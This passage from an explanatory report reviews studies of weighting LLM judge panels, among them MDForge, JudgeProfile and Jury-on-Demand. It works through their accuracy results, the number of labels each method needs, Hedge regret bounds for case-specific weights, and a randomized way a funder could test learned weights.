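*MDForge* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested weights that change over time. Its AI agent, also called MDForge, writes programs that simulate molecules. In this test, the programs calculated how strongly small molecules bind to a larger, ring-shaped one. Three evaluators, all language-model agents, review each program. One specialises in the forces between atoms, one in how the simulation samples possible states, and one in the final analysis. Each votes "pass", "uncertain" or "fail" before the program runs and again afterwards.

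An evaluator's weight is

(1 + a)/(2 + a + b),

where a counts the trials in which its first vote agreed with the panel's final verdict, and b counts the trials in which it did not. The weight starts at 1/2, and after five trials it lies between 1/7 and 6/7. In the long run it approaches the evaluator's rate of agreement, so evaluators that agree 90% and 60% of the time would end up with weights in a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Log-odds weights for the same two rates would have a ratio of 5.4 to 1, and Hedge would eventually give the first evaluator practically all the weight.

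The reference verdict is the panel's own second vote, which depends on the same weights. This creates the feedback loop described earlier for consensus scoring. The loop is probably weaker here, because before the second vote the panel sees how well the program's results match laboratory measurements for four training molecules.

Wang and colleagues compared these weights with equal ones on ten other molecules with known binding strengths, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Over five trials, τ averaged 0.40 ± 0.14 with the learned weights and 0.33 ± 0.11 with equal weights. This means that the learned weights put about one and a half more of the 45 pairs in the right order on average.

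This is very weak evidence. The difference would be only 0.9 standard errors if the trials were independent, but they are successive attempts in which the agent keeps revising its program. With learned weights, τ rose from 0.20 in the first trial to 0.56 in the fifth, so the ± figures mostly reflect improvement over time and are a poor guide to how much a second run would differ. The evaluators also have equal weights until the first trial is over, so the first result can't reflect their records. Wang and colleagues describe the weighting as a stabilising component and attribute most of MDForge's performance to its detailed diagnostics and specialised critiques.

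### Weights fitted once

In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Faustino and three collaborators reported a much larger gain from learned weights. Ten language-model judges each scored the same 10,000 answers for a different quality, such as factuality, conciseness or creativity. The reference scores came from another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, which rated each answer in the role of one of eight personas chosen at random. The plain average of the ten judges explained 24% of the variance in these ratings. A small neural network that learned how to combine the scores explained 57%, and a simpler model that passes each judge's score through its own curve and adds the results explained 56%. The post gives no error bars.

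These weights reflect what the simulated raters liked, not how often each judge is right. For example, one judge's rubric, printed in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), reserves its top score of 4.0 for exceptionally thorough explanations, so a high weight for that judge means that the raters liked thorough explanations. The learned models could also correct for differences in scale and leniency between the judges and the raters, which a plain average can't do, so part of the gain may come from that correction rather than from unequal weights.

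The simpler model's output depended strongly on the scores for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style, but weakly or inconsistently on those for harmlessness, privacy and bias. This may be because few of the answers raised such problems or because the personas didn't care about them. Either way, a panel with these weights would give its safety judges little influence, even in the rare cases where they matter most.

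#### Weights on attributes within one judge

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, weighted the attributes that each individual judge assessed. They asked 21 language models to compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, and to pick an overall winner. For each judge and each of 17 datasets, they then learned how much weight to give each attribute to match the reference labels. These labels came from human preferences, AI preferences or benchmark criteria.

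On pairs not used for training, the judges' average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 improved. Excluding one dataset, where clear differences in style made the labels easy to predict, reduced the average gain from 5.49 to 3.99 percentage points.

The result doesn't show which judges to trust, because every judge gets its own set of attribute weights. It isn't a comparison with equal weights either, since the baseline is the judge's own overall verdict. What it does show is that a judge's detailed observations can be more useful than its conclusion. The table gives the gain in percentage points for four judges, by the number of labels per dataset:

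| Judge | Accuracy without reweighting | 32 labels | 256 labels | All training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | +2.23 | +3.99 | +5.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | +0.47 | +4.06 | +4.84 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | −0.83 | +1.67 | +3.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | −0.24 | +3.25 | +5.13 |

Using 256 labels for each of the 17 datasets takes 4,352 labels in total. The test set has about 12,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.4 percentage points, and the smallest changes could be luck. Still, 32 labels per dataset are clearly too few to rely on, since two of the four judges got slightly worse with that many.

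Cao and colleagues also found that, among 19 of the judges, pairs that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Some disagreements on a panel may therefore be about priorities, and a funder could adjust an evaluator's priorities instead of giving it less weight. But these pairs agreed much less often about factual accuracy (64.2%) and the correctness of the final answer (66.0%), so different priorities are only part of the explanation.

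### How many labels a more complex weighting needs

Giving each judge one weight ignores how the judges' verdicts interact. For example, judge A might be reliable only when judge B disagrees with it. A table with a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts can capture any such pattern, but it needs many labels. Seven judges with yes-or-no verdicts can produce 128 combinations, or 2,187 if they can also declare a tie. Many of these may never occur in the labelled cases, and for those the table can only use the overall average.

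Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, studied when such a table is better than a linear weighting. With n labels and M combinations that are about equally common, the table's estimation error is of order M·ln M/n. For a linear weighting of K judges, it is at most of order √(K/n). Ignoring constants, 800 labels give 0.78 for a table with 128 combinations and 0.09 for a linear weighting of seven judges. The table is better only if the interactions it captures reduce the error by more than this difference.

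Zhu and colleagues compared the table with simpler methods, such as a calibrated average, one reliability weight per judge, or regression, using seven judges and four labelled datasets. They used 20 to 800 labels for fitting and another 200 to 600 to choose the judges and the method. The simpler methods had a lower mean squared error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and number of labels, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 11. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, the error with 300 labels was 0.186 for the simpler methods and 0.203 for the table. On Arena100K, a set of human votes between chatbots, the errors with 400 labels were almost identical (0.2324 and 0.2331).

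The table did much better in artificial data where the right answer depended on all six relevant verdicts together, for instance on whether an odd number of judges said yes. No weighted sum can represent such a rule. The table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 once the labelled cases covered every combination. Real judges seem to interact much less.

The 16 wins don't show that learned weights beat equal ones, because the simpler methods included the plain average. Zhu and colleagues say that averaging worked well on RewardBench and Arena100K, but that LLMBar required learned weights. They recommend starting with a strong single judge, an average and one or two regression models, and adding complexity only if it improves results on separate labelled cases. By default, they would use half of the labels for fitting, a quarter for choosing judges and a quarter for comparing methods.

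### Weights that change from case to case

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds complexity in another way, by letting each judge's weight depend on the case. In its system, Jury-on-Demand, ten language models scored summaries, as well as answers based on retrieved documents, for completeness, relevance and groundedness (whether the source supports the text). For answers, relevance referred to the retrieved documents. For each judge, task and quality, a statistical model was trained to predict whether the judge's score would be close to the reference score, based on features of the text such as its length, readability and topic. For each new case, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by those predictions.

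The datasets contained between about 4,100 and 9,200 labelled cases for each task and quality. Li and colleagues used 60% of the cases for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The table shows the average τ between the panel's scores and the reference scores over ten random splits of the data, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.04:

| Task and quality | Equal weights | Fixed weights from each judge's τ | Fixed weights from regression | Jury-on-Demand |
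|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, completeness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Summaries, groundedness | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Answers, completeness | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Answers, groundedness | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Answers, relevance | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Li and colleagues write that their method had the highest average in all six categories, but by their own figures it lost on the groundedness of summaries and tied on their relevance.

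The largest gain, on the completeness of answers, is also the hardest to interpret. Li and colleagues made incomplete answers by deleting sentences from complete ones, and set the reference scores accordingly rather than collecting them from people. Jury-on-Demand could see how long each answer was, so it may have learned to pick strict judges for answers that looked cut short and lenient judges for the rest. It would then be partly grading the answers itself rather than identifying good judges. In the other five categories, Jury-on-Demand beat the best fixed weighting by at most 0.03.

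The fixed weights also had mixed results. Regression beat equal weights in four of the six categories, but by more than 0.02 in only one. Weights based on each judge's own τ, the closest to a track record, did worse than equal weights in all three categories for answers. Li and colleagues converted τ to weights with a softmax. On the groundedness of answers, where the judges' τ ranged from 0.06 to 0.63, a standard softmax would give the best judge less than twice the weight of the worst. Weights that similar would barely change the average score, so the drop is surprising. It may come from a detail of the implementation or from how τ treats tied scores.

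Jury-on-Demand also worked fairly well on unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues left each of seven datasets out of training in turn, then tested the system on it. It did better than a fixed jury on six. The exception was a set of news summaries, where its τ was 0.63 and the fixed jury's was 0.68.

### One weight or one for each kind of case

In the same study, Gemma 3 27B had a τ of 0.51 when it assessed whether summaries were grounded in their source, but only 0.06 when it did the same for answers. A single weight based on the average would be too low for summaries and too high for answers.

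Suppose a panel reviews 800 pieces of code and 200 pieces of medical advice. Evaluator A errs on 5% of the code and 40% of the medical advice, while B errs on 15% of both. A makes 120 errors in total and B makes 150, so at the usual learning rate for two evaluators, A ends up with 90% of the weight. A has that same weight on medical advice, even though it makes 50 more errors there than B. A's total penalty doesn't reveal this weakness, because 120 errors spread evenly across the code and medical advice would give the same total.

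The funder can run one copy of Hedge for code and another for medicine. Following the better evaluator on each subject would produce 70 errors, compared with 120 for following A throughout. The combined regret bound rises from about 19 to 25, much less than the 50-error improvement in the benchmark.

The price increases if the funder distinguishes more kinds of case, because each copy learns only from its own outcomes. With M equally common kinds, the regret bound grows by a factor of √M. The funder also needs enough outcomes of every kind to rank the evaluators. For ten evaluators, the earlier formulas give the following figures, where the last column assumes a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence that every ranking has the right evaluator on top:

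| Kinds of case | Regret bound over 1,000 cases | Outcomes needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 1,039 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,354 |
| 10 | 107 | about 15,000 |
| 100 | 339 | about 196,000 |

Collecting enough outcomes takes especially long for rare kinds of cases. If only 2% of the cases are medical, the funder will need about 52,000 cases to collect 1,039 medical outcomes. The funder must also define the kinds before it sees the outcomes, since otherwise it could always find one in which a mediocre evaluator happened to do well.

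The method for specialists, described earlier, is a compromise. The funder enters each evaluator once as a generalist, which is always awake, and once for each kind of case, awake only for that kind. Ten evaluators and ten kinds make 110 entries. Over 1,000 cases, the group's regret relative to the best single evaluator is then at most about 48, compared with 107 for separate copies of Hedge. But the group may take longer to specialise. For a kind with 100 cases, the bound on regret relative to the best evaluator for that kind is about 27 at the same learning rate, compared with 11 for a separate copy.

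Jury-on-Demand doesn't use fixed categories, so if a judge does badly on long legal texts, the system can also become more cautious about it on long financial texts. This uses labels more efficiently than separate categories would, but it still took thousands of them, and the predictions were only moderately good. Given one case that a judge scored well and one that it scored badly, the system predicted higher reliability for the one it scored well between 61% and 78% of the time in the two categories for which Li and colleagues give figures. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

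### Tests with real outcomes

None of these experiments measured whether learned weights lead to decisions with higher welfare. Most measured agreement with labels or with another AI's ratings. MDForge came closest because its final test compared predictions with measured binding strengths, though accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to good decisions.

Wang and colleagues also made one real choice, using MDForge's best program to rank ten new candidate molecules and sending the top one, bromantane, to a laboratory. It bound about four times as tightly as a reference molecule already known to bind very strongly. They didn't measure the other nine, so nobody knows whether bromantane was the best choice. They also didn't check which molecule a panel with equal weights would have led them to pick.

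A funder could test the weights at little cost. For each grant, it would compare the project the panel recommends under learned weights with the one it recommends under equal weights. If they differ, the funder would toss a coin to choose between them. It would later compare the average welfare of the projects chosen by each method, so it would need outcomes only for the projects it chose. Suppose the recommendations differ on 20% of grants, learned weights improve welfare by 0.15 on those grants, and welfare has a standard deviation of 0.3. The funder would then need about 630 grants, including about 126 where the recommendations differ, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level.
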